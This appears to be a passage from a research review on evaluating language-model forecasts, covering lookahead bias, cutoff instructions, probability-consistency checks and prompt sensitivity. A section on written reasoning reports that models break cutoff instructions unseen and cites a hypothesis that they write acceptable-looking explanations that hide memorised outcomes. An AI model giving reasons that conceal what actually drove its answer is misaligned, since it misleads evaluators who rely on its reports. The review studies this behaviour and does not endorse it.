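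Another way to separate the two effects is to change the names in forecasts of events that happened after the model's release. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. They gave the model a share's daily returns over the previous sixty days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The forecasts covered 15 August to 23 December 2025, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Adding the company's name made the model's probabilities slightly less consistent with each other, and adding a news headline made them much less consistent. Both differences were statistically significant. A name can therefore change a model's forecasts even when the model can't have memorized the outcome.

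### Two wordings of one question

Two of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues checked in 2024 concern wording. A model should give the same probability to a question and its paraphrase. The probabilities it gives to a question and its negation should add up to 100%, as with "Will the bank cut its rate in June?" and "Will the bank not cut its rate in June?" The researchers sent each question separately, so the model could not adjust one answer to match another.

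To measure how serious a violation is, they imagined a trader betting against the model. Suppose the model gives an event a 50% chance under one wording and a 60% chance under another. The two forecasts act as prices in two markets on the same event. The trader moves the price in both markets to a common value, p′. For each market, the payment in dollars depends on the old price p and the new price p′:

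log(p′/p) if the event happens
log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not

Here log is the natural logarithm. The trader chooses p′ so that the total is the same whatever happens, which in this case requires a price of about 55.05%. At that price, the payments in cents are as follows.

| Outcome | Price moved from 50% | Price moved from 60% | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | +9.62 | −8.61 | +1.0 |
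| The event does not happen | −10.65 | +11.66 | +1.0 |

The trader makes about one cent either way. For any two forecasts p and q of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

and it equals zero when p = q. The same formula works for a negation if the researcher first subtracts the second forecast from 100%. A model that gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening has in effect forecast both 50% and 40%, which again gives a profit of about one cent.

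The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 1% and 11% are also ten points apart, but the trader could make almost six cents from them. This is reasonable, because the second probability is eleven times the first.

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when the guaranteed profit was at least one cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites and 53% on questions written from news articles. It failed 58% and 52% of the negation checks on the same two sets. Some of these failures may be due to chance rather than wording, because each check compares only two forecasts.

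### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

If more consistent models were also more accurate, a researcher could rank models by consistency without waiting for outcomes. Paleka and colleagues compared several models' violations of ten consistency rules with their Brier scores. The table shows the correlations for three of the rules. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate.

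| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional rule, which multiplies probabilities to get the chance of two events together, is harder to satisfy by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything passes every paraphrase and negation check but fails this one, because its forecast for the two events together should be 50% of 50%, or 25%.

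Even the high correlations need some caution, because Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and a more capable model is likely to be better at both forecasting and probability. Errors on a general test of college-level knowledge also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The conditional rule was clearly more informative than this test, but the paraphrase rule was about as informative on the first set and less informative on the second. Adjusting a model's forecasts to pass particular checks did not reliably make them more accurate.

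All the questions concerned events after the models' training cutoffs, so memory of the outcomes could not affect these correlations, but it could in a backtest. A model that remembered every outcome would answer 0% or 100% each time, and as Andrews and Sarkar point out, its forecasts would be perfectly consistent. Checks based on the rules of probability therefore cannot replace a test that changes names or dates, and they might even give better scores to models that remember more.

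### Are newer models more consistent?

The best recent models are much more consistent than o1-mini appeared to be, although nobody seems to have repeated the exact 2024 checks on them. Andrews and Sarkar compared fifteen models on their questions about share returns. For each share, they asked for the probabilities of fourteen related events and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a small fall a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and either one 81.67%. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a trader could exploit the 3.34-point gap with three equal bets and make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

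That was an unusually bad case for GPT-OSS-120B, whose average was 0.2 cents. The average for Mistral Small 3.2 was 20 cents. The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score largely matched ranking them by these averages, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models had training data from the period in question, which could have improved their accuracy.

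Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the forecasts about ten times as inconsistent. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became much less consistent when they told it to start from how often past returns had fallen in each range, even though that instruction looks useful. Simply giving the model those frequencies made its probabilities more consistent.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the effects of wording from deeper inconsistencies in seven models that were current in October 2026. Each question came with a short set of records, such as the past reliability of a news source. Suppose a source has reported some claim. Potash would ask for the probability that the claim is true, and separately for the probabilities that the source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that it is true if the source is careless.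 If the last three answers are 70%, 90% and 50%, the first should be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

A model that answered 70% would be eight points off. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 1.5 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9.

Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". If the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one varies around zero as the wording changes, the model is only unstable, and averaging its answers will help. If the gap keeps the same sign and size, the model's judgements contradict each other in every wording. The table gives both kinds of error for five of the models in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

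| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's persistent gap is small enough to be due to chance, so its errors come mostly from instability, while Gemini's persistent gap is too large to be due to chance. Averaging over several wordings would improve GLM's consistency a lot and Gemini's much less. The variation between wordings may also include ordinary variation between runs.

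Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while GLM used about 6,700. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the check can identify answers that deserve less trust. Potash's questions concern invented or supplied records instead of real events, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes, but the results may not apply to forecasts of inflation or elections.

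### When a change in the prompt makes little difference

Some prompt changes have almost no effect. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later. By varying the larger sum, they worked out the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. They then repeated the experiment with six models and 36 names for the user. The model accounted for 97.9% of the variance in the interest rates, and the version of the prompt for 0.31%, which was not statistically significant.

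The 97.9% figure is high partly because the models disagreed so much. In the main experiment, the implied rate was 3.8% for GPT-5 mini and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and even a noticeable effect of the name would look small next to such large differences. When Fish and colleagues grouped the names, they found that Gemini 3 Pro's choices depended on whether the name suggested a man or a woman. The overall result is still reassuring, but it concerns the name of the person asking. A model's training data may include a great deal about what happened to Kodak but is unlikely to include anything about an invented user. The researchers also based each interest rate on hundreds of answers, which removes much of the random variation that remains when comparing two single forecasts.

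Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, found moderate stability in a task closer to forecasting. Collodel gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and told it to simulate thirty traders, each forecasting future interest rates. Collodel used the spread of these forecasts to predict how much market rates would move the next day. Over 293 conferences, the correlation between the spread and the actual move was about 0.5 for two-year and ten-year rates, and somewhat lower for three-month rates.

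Collodel wrote fifteen variants of the prompt and ran them on thirty conferences. Ten made minor changes, such as replacing "trading decision" with "investment choice", and five reworded larger parts. Collodel calculated a reliability score, the share of the variance in the results that came from differences between conferences rather than between prompts. It was 0.655 for three-month rates, 0.595 for two-year rates and 0.548 for ten-year rates. By the usual conventions, the first score is good and the other two are fair.

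But each variant ran only once per conference, so these scores also include ordinary variation between runs. When Collodel repeated a single prompt many times, the reliability of one run was only about 0.1 to 0.5. The two calculations used different sets of conferences, so they are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that rewording the prompt added much to this variation.

Models can also respond differently to the same rewording. In Riasat's experiment, the two wordings that produced very different gene lists from Gemini 3 produced nearly identical lists from another model. Stability in one model is therefore weak evidence of stability in another.

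Larger changes to Collodel's prompt had a much clearer effect. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote the prompt several times to improve the predictions. On conferences not used in the rewriting, the correlation with market movements was 0.47 for the original prompt, 0.57 for the second version and 0.37 for the third. The second version instructed the model to make the traders disagree more when the transcript was ambiguous, and the third specified how far apart their forecasts should be. These instructions changed the task itself, so a different result is unsurprising. They would not count as irrelevant changes in a prompt sensitivity test, but a researcher choosing between the prompts might well consider all three reasonable ways to ask for the same thing.

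## Do other ways of detecting leaked knowledge agree?

Every test described so far compares a model's answers to different versions of a prompt, so its result depends on the assumption that the change should not affect the answer. Other ways of detecting leaked knowledge do not need this assumption. Researchers have asked models to recite past figures, compared accuracy before and after the training cutoff, and checked whether forecasts are better where a model's memory is stronger. Like the fake date tests, these methods indicate that a cutoff instruction does not reliably keep later knowledge out of an answer, but their results are less consistent on how much that knowledge improves forecasts.

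### How much do models remember?

In early work, Sarkar and Vafa asked a model to list the risks companies faced, based on their pre-pandemic calls with investors. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) recount in *Total Recall?* that the model sometimes mentioned pandemics and Covid. It could also often "forecast" the winner of a close election. These examples show that later knowledge can leak, but the method works only when something as distinctive as a pandemic has happened.

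A direct recall test works for any statistic. The researcher gives the model the name of a series and a date, and asks for the figure. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) ran this test in *The Memorization Problem* on a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023. The table gives the model's average absolute errors.

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
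|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Economic growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily closing level | 0.61% | 16.87% |

GPT-4o could also date front pages of *The Wall Street Journal* from their headlines. For pages from before the cutoff, it gave the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. So removing the date from a prompt is of little use if the prompt still contains that day's news.

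Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of the later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. Accuracy was only 40% for quarters after the model's real training cutoff, but there were at most six such quarters.

Crane and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and found that it recalled unemployment and inflation precisely but growth poorly. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 1.07 percentage points for quarterly growth at an annual rate. They suggest that differences in models or prompts may explain why they found weaker recall than Lopez-Lira and colleagues did.

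Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model knew when each figure became public. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, they asked it for the latest month of data available for each of 13 statistics. On 20.2% of days, most of the model's answers about at least one statistic cited a figure that the agency had not yet released. The model also often cited an old figure when a newer one was available. When they told it to be less cautious, it gave fewer outdated answers about consumer prices but more premature ones. A model that recalls release dates this imprecisely cannot exactly follow an instruction to use only information available before a cutoff date.

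A correct answer in a recall test is good evidence that the model has stored the figure, especially when it gets long runs of figures right. But a model that answers incorrectly may still have stored the figure, and another prompt may bring it out. For example, GPT-4o's average error for Apple's month-end share price was 36% when the prompt gave only the date, and 6% when it also included the previous two months' prices. Much of that improvement is ordinary extrapolation, since a share price rarely changes by a third in a month. But the model also got the direction of the change right more often, in 84% of months instead of 73%.

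### Can a model answer as if it were earlier?

A model that remembers an outcome may still be able to leave it out of an answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this by prompting GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion weights) to answer as though their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The table gives an example of each kind of question and the average success rate.

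| Kind of question | Example | Answer from the earlier date | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the American president? (cutoff 2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place? (cutoff 2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The counterfactual questions are the most like forecasting. The Tokyo Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. To answer "2020", the model has to exclude the pandemic because it came after the cutoff, and infer what people expected without it. A backtest requires the same reasoning, because later events affect inflation or share prices in ways the prompt doesn't state.

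Reasoning models did much better on these questions. Averaged over two versions of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 71% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o.

But a model can answer the factual and counterfactual questions correctly without setting its knowledge aside. They offered two answers, one that fitted the model's real knowledge and one that fitted the earlier date. A model that remembers why the Games were late can work out that the researcher wants the answer 2020, but only by using the knowledge it was supposed to set aside. In a backtest, the model has no such pair of answers and must produce the probability it would have given without knowing the outcome.

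### Accuracy before and after the training cutoff

If a cutoff instruction works, a model should forecast events covered by its training data no better than equally difficult later events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the other 276 outcomes became known after January 2025, the latest cutoff.

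Each model answered every question under four conditions, with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers averaged three answers for each condition, then calculated

gap = average Brier score on the later questions − average Brier score on the earlier questions

A positive gap means the model did better on events in its training data. Without the instruction, the average scores were about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, a gap of about 0.13. The instruction narrowed the gap by 48%, to about 0.07.

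It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to ignore heavily reported events such as elections. That would also fit the large differences in the fake date tests around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

The remaining gap was larger for the three reasoning models than for the other six, and step-by-step reasoning did not reduce it in either group.

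| Models | Gap with a direct answer | Gap with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Reasoning models did better on the counterfactual questions, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks differ. A model that is good at working out which of two answers a researcher expects may still be bad at keeping its knowledge of an outcome from affecting the probability it gives. Three models are also too few to show that training for reasoning caused the larger gap.

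### Were the later questions simply harder?

A gap could appear without leaked knowledge if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this with the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The right comparison is with the models' gap of 0.07 that remains with the cutoff instruction, which is more than six times as large. The paper instead uses 0.13, the models' gap without the instruction.

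They also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, whose outcomes fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21, so greater general ability does not explain its lead on the 2024 questions.

The human comparison doesn't account for how far ahead the model was told to forecast. The instruction always gave January 2023 as the cutoff, so a model that followed it would have to forecast at most about sixteen months ahead for the earlier questions, but at least two years ahead for the later ones. That alone might make it do worse on the later questions, whereas the people on Metaculus had up-to-date news for both sets.

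The models' scores worsened abruptly at their own training cutoffs. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. A longer horizon should make accuracy decline gradually, so these jumps are hard to explain unless the models were using knowledge from after January 2023.

DeepSeek's training data included both news from autumn 2024 and the answers to that autumn's questions, and either could have improved its forecasts. The study gives strong evidence that the models broke the instruction, but it can't distinguish lookahead bias from context bias.

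### Are forecasts better where recall is stronger?

Remembering something related to a question does not always help a model answer it. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models questions about economic cause and effect from 68 research papers, and tested whether they could identify the papers. Commercial models gave the title, an author and the journal correctly in 22.7% of cases, but individual models were not consistently more accurate on questions from papers they recognised. A model may also have learned a paper's findings without being able to identify the paper.

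Gao and colleagues developed a test of whether memory gets into forecasts. They used Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and a training cutoff of December 2023. First they gave it only a company's name, its stock code and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The permitted answers were "up", "down" and "unknown". They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and defined its Lookahead Propensity as

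LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The model is almost certain to name a direction when the value is near one, and to answer "unknown" when it is near zero. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999, although the prompt did not mention the government loan.

The measure seems to capture memory. About 23% of the values from before the training cutoff were at least 0.95, but all 7,806 values for 2024 were below 0.0001. Before the cutoff, the direction the model favoured predicted actual returns only when LAP was in the upper half of its range.

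In the second step, the model read 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 and judged whether each was good, neutral or bad news for the share price. Gao and colleagues scored these forecasts as 1, 0 and −1. On average, a forecast one step higher went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. They then let this effect vary with recall and estimated it as

effect of one step = 0.141 + 0.162 × LAP

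The effect is 0.141 points where the model recalls nothing and 0.303 points where it is certain of a direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP adds 0.067 points, about 32% of the 0.21 average effect. In a second experiment, the model predicted companies' capital spending two quarters ahead from their calls with investors, and the corresponding figure was 12%. Neither percentage measures how much of the model's accuracy comes from memory.

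Behind the test is a simple extension of Sarkar and Vafa's definition, in which an outcome is Y = μ + ε and nobody could have foreseen ε. Gao and colleagues write the forecast as

forecast = μ + γLε

Here L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, from 0 to 1, and γ is how much that memory affects the forecast. If γ is zero, memory doesn't affect the forecast even when the model remembers everything. If γL is one half, the expected squared error is a quarter of what it would be without memorization. Since LAP is a proxy for L, forecasts that perform better at high LAP suggest that γ is above zero.

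The test can miss very strong memory, because perfect recall produces the same relationship between forecast and outcome as honest forecasting. In both cases, when the forecast is one point higher, the outcome is on average one point higher. Only partial memory makes the relationship steeper. The proof therefore assumes that the relationship does not get weaker as recall rises, which researchers can check by estimating the relationship separately at several levels of LAP.

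A positive result can also occur without leaked knowledge. Newspapers write more about large price moves, so a model is more likely to remember them. On those days, a correct judgement of the headline will coincide with a larger return even if the model remembers nothing. Gao and colleagues adjust for the average return of each company and each date, but this does not remove the problem. A researcher could check for this by measuring a newer model's recall of dates after an older model's cutoff, then testing whether the older model's forecasts also work better on the dates the newer one remembers.

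After the training cutoff, the extra effect of recall was no longer statistically significant in either experiment. This is consistent with memory having caused the effect, but the evidence is weak because LAP was so close to zero in every case that it barely varied. The headline forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, with an effect of 0.436 points per step. The model therefore had some real forecasting ability, even though memory may have improved its earlier results.

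Another approach, membership inference, uses the probabilities a model gives to a text to infer whether the text was in its training data. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied five such methods to seven small models to try to tell which had trained on data from a given date. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detection using the raw scores reached 0.99. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for some models giving higher scores to everything, the results fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. The raw scores had mostly reflected differences between models rather than what each had memorized. Gao and colleagues used only one model, so such differences cannot explain their results.

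### Can the written reasoning reveal a leak?

A model's reasoning can sometimes reveal leaked knowledge. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any country would join NATO in 2023, and told it to use only knowledge from before that year. It answered 100%, and its reasoning included the claim that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the new member's accession, though neither had done so by 1 January 2023.

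Such open violations were rare. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' step-by-step reasoning on the earlier questions for information from after the stated cutoff. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. Human reviewers read a sample of 36 and agreed with GPT-4o in 94% of cases.

Open violations are too rare to explain the remaining gaps of 0.097 and 0.067. If 1.8% of the answers cited later events, and each citation turned a forecast of 50% into a perfect one, the average Brier score would improve by less than 0.01. Most of the advantage must have come from forecasts whose explanations mentioned no later events. Eliseev and Seleznev saw the same thing in one DeepSeek forecast, for November 2008, which changed with the date although its explanation mentioned no later events.

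Li and colleagues think that training rewards models both for following instructions and for reaching correct answers, so the models learn to write acceptable reasons for outcomes they have memorized. They did not test this directly. The reasoning models' explanations were only 0.6 percentage points cleaner than the other models', which is little evidence that the two groups differ in how they hide leaked knowledge.

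### What each method can detect

The methods miss different cases of leaked knowledge, so a researcher can learn more by combining them. For example, she might use a recall test to find which outcomes a model can recall, then check whether its forecasts are unusually accurate for those outcomes.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake date tests | Many answers to each prompt, and grounds for thinking that the date itself has little effect | Forecasts that change with the date | Leaked knowledge that affects both forecasts equally |
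| Direct recall | Past figures to compare with the answers | Figures that the model has memorized | Memories that only another prompt would bring out, and whether forecasts use them |
| Questions with an earlier cutoff | Questions whose answers changed after that date | Failure to answer as of the earlier date | Use of later knowledge to work out the expected answer |
| Accuracy before and after training | Enough questions of similar difficulty on both sides of the training cutoff | An advantage on events that the training data cover | Whether the advantage comes from outcomes or circumstances |
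| Lookahead Propensity | Access to the model's token probabilities, and many past outcomes | Forecasts that work better where recall is stronger | Memories that a name and date do not bring out |
| Reading the explanations | Written reasoning and someone to check it | Open references to later events | Knowledge that affects the forecast without appearing in the text |

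## What does a failed test show about the evaluation?

A failed prompt sensitivity test shows that something that should not matter changes the answers for a particular model, prompt and scoring method. The researcher therefore can't simply trust the evaluation's score. Eliseev and Seleznev treat a failure as a serious reason to question a model's measured accuracy and its rank among other models. But the failure alone does not show why the answers changed, how far the score is from the model's accuracy on future events, or whether a better evaluation would rank the models differently.

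### How wrong is the score?

The gap between real-date and fake-date forecasts does not measure the error in a backtest score, or even show its direction. Kimi's printed interest rate forecast for November 2008 was exactly right with the real date and 2.5 points too high with the fake one. But DeepSeek's printed inflation forecast from May 2021, in test II, was further from the outcome with the real date than with the fake one.

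The effect on rankings is just as uncertain. Suppose model A has an average error of 0.4 points in a backtest and model B has 0.6. If memory reduced both errors by 0.3 points, the models' errors on future events will be about 0.7 and 0.9, and A is still better. But if memory reduced A's error by 0.3 points and B's by only 0.05, their future errors will be about 0.7 and 0.65, and B is better. Both models could fail the fake date tests in either case.

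### Why might a model fail the fake date tests?

In test I, every model's printed forecast of the interest rate from November 2008 was 2.5 points higher with the fake date. Eliseev and Seleznev describe several ways such a gap could arise. The table applies them to this case, in which the cutoff date was November 2005.

| Possible cause | How it could produce the gap | Does it mean lookahead bias in the backtest? |
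|---|---|---|
| Later knowledge leaks into the real-date forecast | The model remembers that the Fed cut its rate to zero | Yes |
| Later knowledge leaks only into the fake-date forecast | The model remembers the high inflation of 2021–2022 and expects the Fed to raise its rate | No |
| The model takes the forecast date for the cutoff | The model uses news of the banking crisis from before 15 November 2008 | No, because a backtest allows this knowledge |
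| The model draws on different permitted knowledge for each date | The model thinks of the 2001 recession when the date is 2008, and of general rules about inflation when it is 2030 | No |
| The model reacts to particular numbers | Something about "2030" itself raises the forecast | No |

A researcher can check the real-date forecasts for leaked outcomes with Gao and colleagues' recall test, which checks whether forecasts are more accurate where the model's memory is stronger. The recall question has to use the date of the outcome, so for a one-year forecast from November 2008 she would ask about November 2009. She should generate the forecasts exactly as in the backtest, and repeat the analysis on outcomes from after the training cutoff, where the link between memory and accuracy should disappear. Eighty quarterly dates may be too few to detect this link, since Gao and colleagues used more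 than 90,000 headlines.

She can test whether knowledge leaks into the fake-date forecasts by keeping the date in 2030 and moving the cutoff from 2005 to August 2025, which permits the model to use nearly everything it knows. If the forecasts change a lot, the model was probably keeping the later knowledge out under the 2005 cutoff. If they stay the same, that knowledge may already have been leaking in, or it may not be useful for these forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev's check of date sensitivity already produced the forecasts needed for this test, for five sets of statistics.

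A model that confuses the two dates may do better with a clearer prompt. The researcher can tell the model to use nothing from the three years between the cutoff and the forecast date except the statistics, and ask it to state, before forecasting, the latest date it may use. If the gap shrinks, confusion was probably part of the cause, although a more emphatic instruction might also reduce leakage. Kimi's reference to the 40% fall in share prices before November 2008 would fit such confusion.

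The researcher could test whether the model draws on different permitted knowledge for each date by adding the same short history of American interest rates, growth and inflation up to November 2005 to both prompts. If the real-date and fake-date forecasts then move closer together, the model had probably been relying on different parts of that history.

Reactions to particular numbers are the easiest to check. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that a forecast might depend on whether a year is odd or even, or whether it often appears in science fiction. A researcher can try many fake dates to see whether the gap between real and fake dates persists, and can also change a statistic slightly, for instance from 3.7% to 3.6%. When Eliseev and Seleznev checked future dates, they found that such reactions were real but usually smaller than that gap.

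Several causes may operate at once, so these tests narrow the possible explanations but may not leave only one. Eliseev and Seleznev consider leaked knowledge and extra context the most likely explanations, because they would expect this behaviour from a model that imitates a well-informed expert. They warn that this reasoning may treat a statistical program too much like a person. The independent evidence that models fail to follow cutoff instructions makes their interpretation more plausible.

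Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make a similar point about evaluations in general in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. Sensitivity to prompt format is a symptom, and researchers need further evidence to identify the fault behind it. Experiments on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have shown that the fault may not be in the model.

### Can the scoring cause a failure?

The best-known example of sensitivity to format is in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They changed only capitalization, spacing, separators and numbering style in prompts for 53 tasks. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, differed by 76 percentage points between formats. The median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. Changing the format could also change which model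 scored higher. When either the 13-billion-parameter or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time.

These models are old, and the scoring may have exaggerated the effect. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues took a model's choice to be the permitted answer, such as A, B, C or D, that it gave the highest probability, rather than reading what it wrote. A model about to write a full sentence might give all four letters tiny probabilities, and their order might be a poor guide to the answer it would have written.

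In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of each prompt. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

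Model rankings also became more stable. Among the four open-weight models, the average correlation between the rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, the conventional scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, so changing the scoring method made hardly any difference. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring.

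Their own human check suggests that this goes too far. People marked twelve answers to each of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the prompt. That share was 48% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Overall accuracy can still stay almost constant, because a new prompt corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

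Some differences arise because the scoring program can't read the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put the same questions to four models with five sets of formatting instructions and collected 140,000 answers. The index is the difference between a model's accuracy with the best instructions and its accuracy with the worst. It averaged 76.3 points over seven tasks for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 points for a Qwen-2.5 model with 72 billion parameters.

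One set of instructions asked for the answer in JSON, a format that programs can easily read, with no other markup. Phi-4 put extra formatting marks in front of its answer 85.3% of the time. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers, and marked 0.7% as correct. Phi-4 failed to follow the instruction, which would matter to anyone who needed JSON, but the 0.7% score is almost useless as a measure of how many questions it could answer. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which left little room for the reasoning that another set of instructions requested.

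Scoring errors can also contribute to a failed fake date test, such as when a program records refusals as forecasts of zero. They probably don't explain the gaps in November 2008, because the models' reasoning differed along with their numbers. A researcher should still read some of the original answers before looking for deeper causes.

### Can a vague prompt cause a failure?

If a prompt leaves the task unclear, small changes in wording can change which task the model performs. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with prompts that explained the task and listed the permitted answers. A minimal prompt might contain a film review without asking the model to judge whether it was positive, and the model might continue the review.

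Each kind of prompt had ten versions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by about 20–30% between the minimal versions but by only 2–3% between the clear ones. On a set of news articles, however, clear instructions lowered the accuracy of every model. Adding two solved examples for each possible answer reduced the variation more consistently. All the models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion weights.

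The prompts in the fake date tests explain the task and the answer format clearly, but they describe the economy with only three statistics, so the date is the only other clue. A researcher could add unemployment, oil prices and the path of the interest rate over the previous year to both prompts and see whether the gap shrinks. If it does, the short prompt probably made the models rely more on the date. The failed test would still count against the original backtest, because that backtest used the short prompt.

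### How much sensitivity remains?

Newer and more capable models still react to small changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) introduced typing errors, added characters around prompts, inserted extra context and paraphrased questions. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the changed questions still contained all the information needed for the answer. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

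| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Characters around the prompt | Extra context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Having Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive. The most damaging changes to words reduced its accuracy by 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 points without. The table's figures probably overstate the effects somewhat, because each is the worst result from several changes and the researchers ran each prompt only once.

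A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The effect on scores may still have been small, because a very small change in score is enough to swap two models that are nearly tied.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

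If a model answers one question correctly in all its versions, a second in half of them and a third in none, the total variance is 0.25, counting correct answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0. Differences between questions account for 0.167 of this and differences between versions for 0.083, so a third of the variance comes from the wording. In the experiment, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models.

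Wording can account for a large share of the variance without having a large effect on the score. If a model answered every question correctly in 95% of its versions, there would be no variance between questions, so all the variance would come from the wording. The model would still score close to 95% on any large random mixture of versions. Since each prompt ran once, the share attributed to wording can also include ordinary variation between runs.

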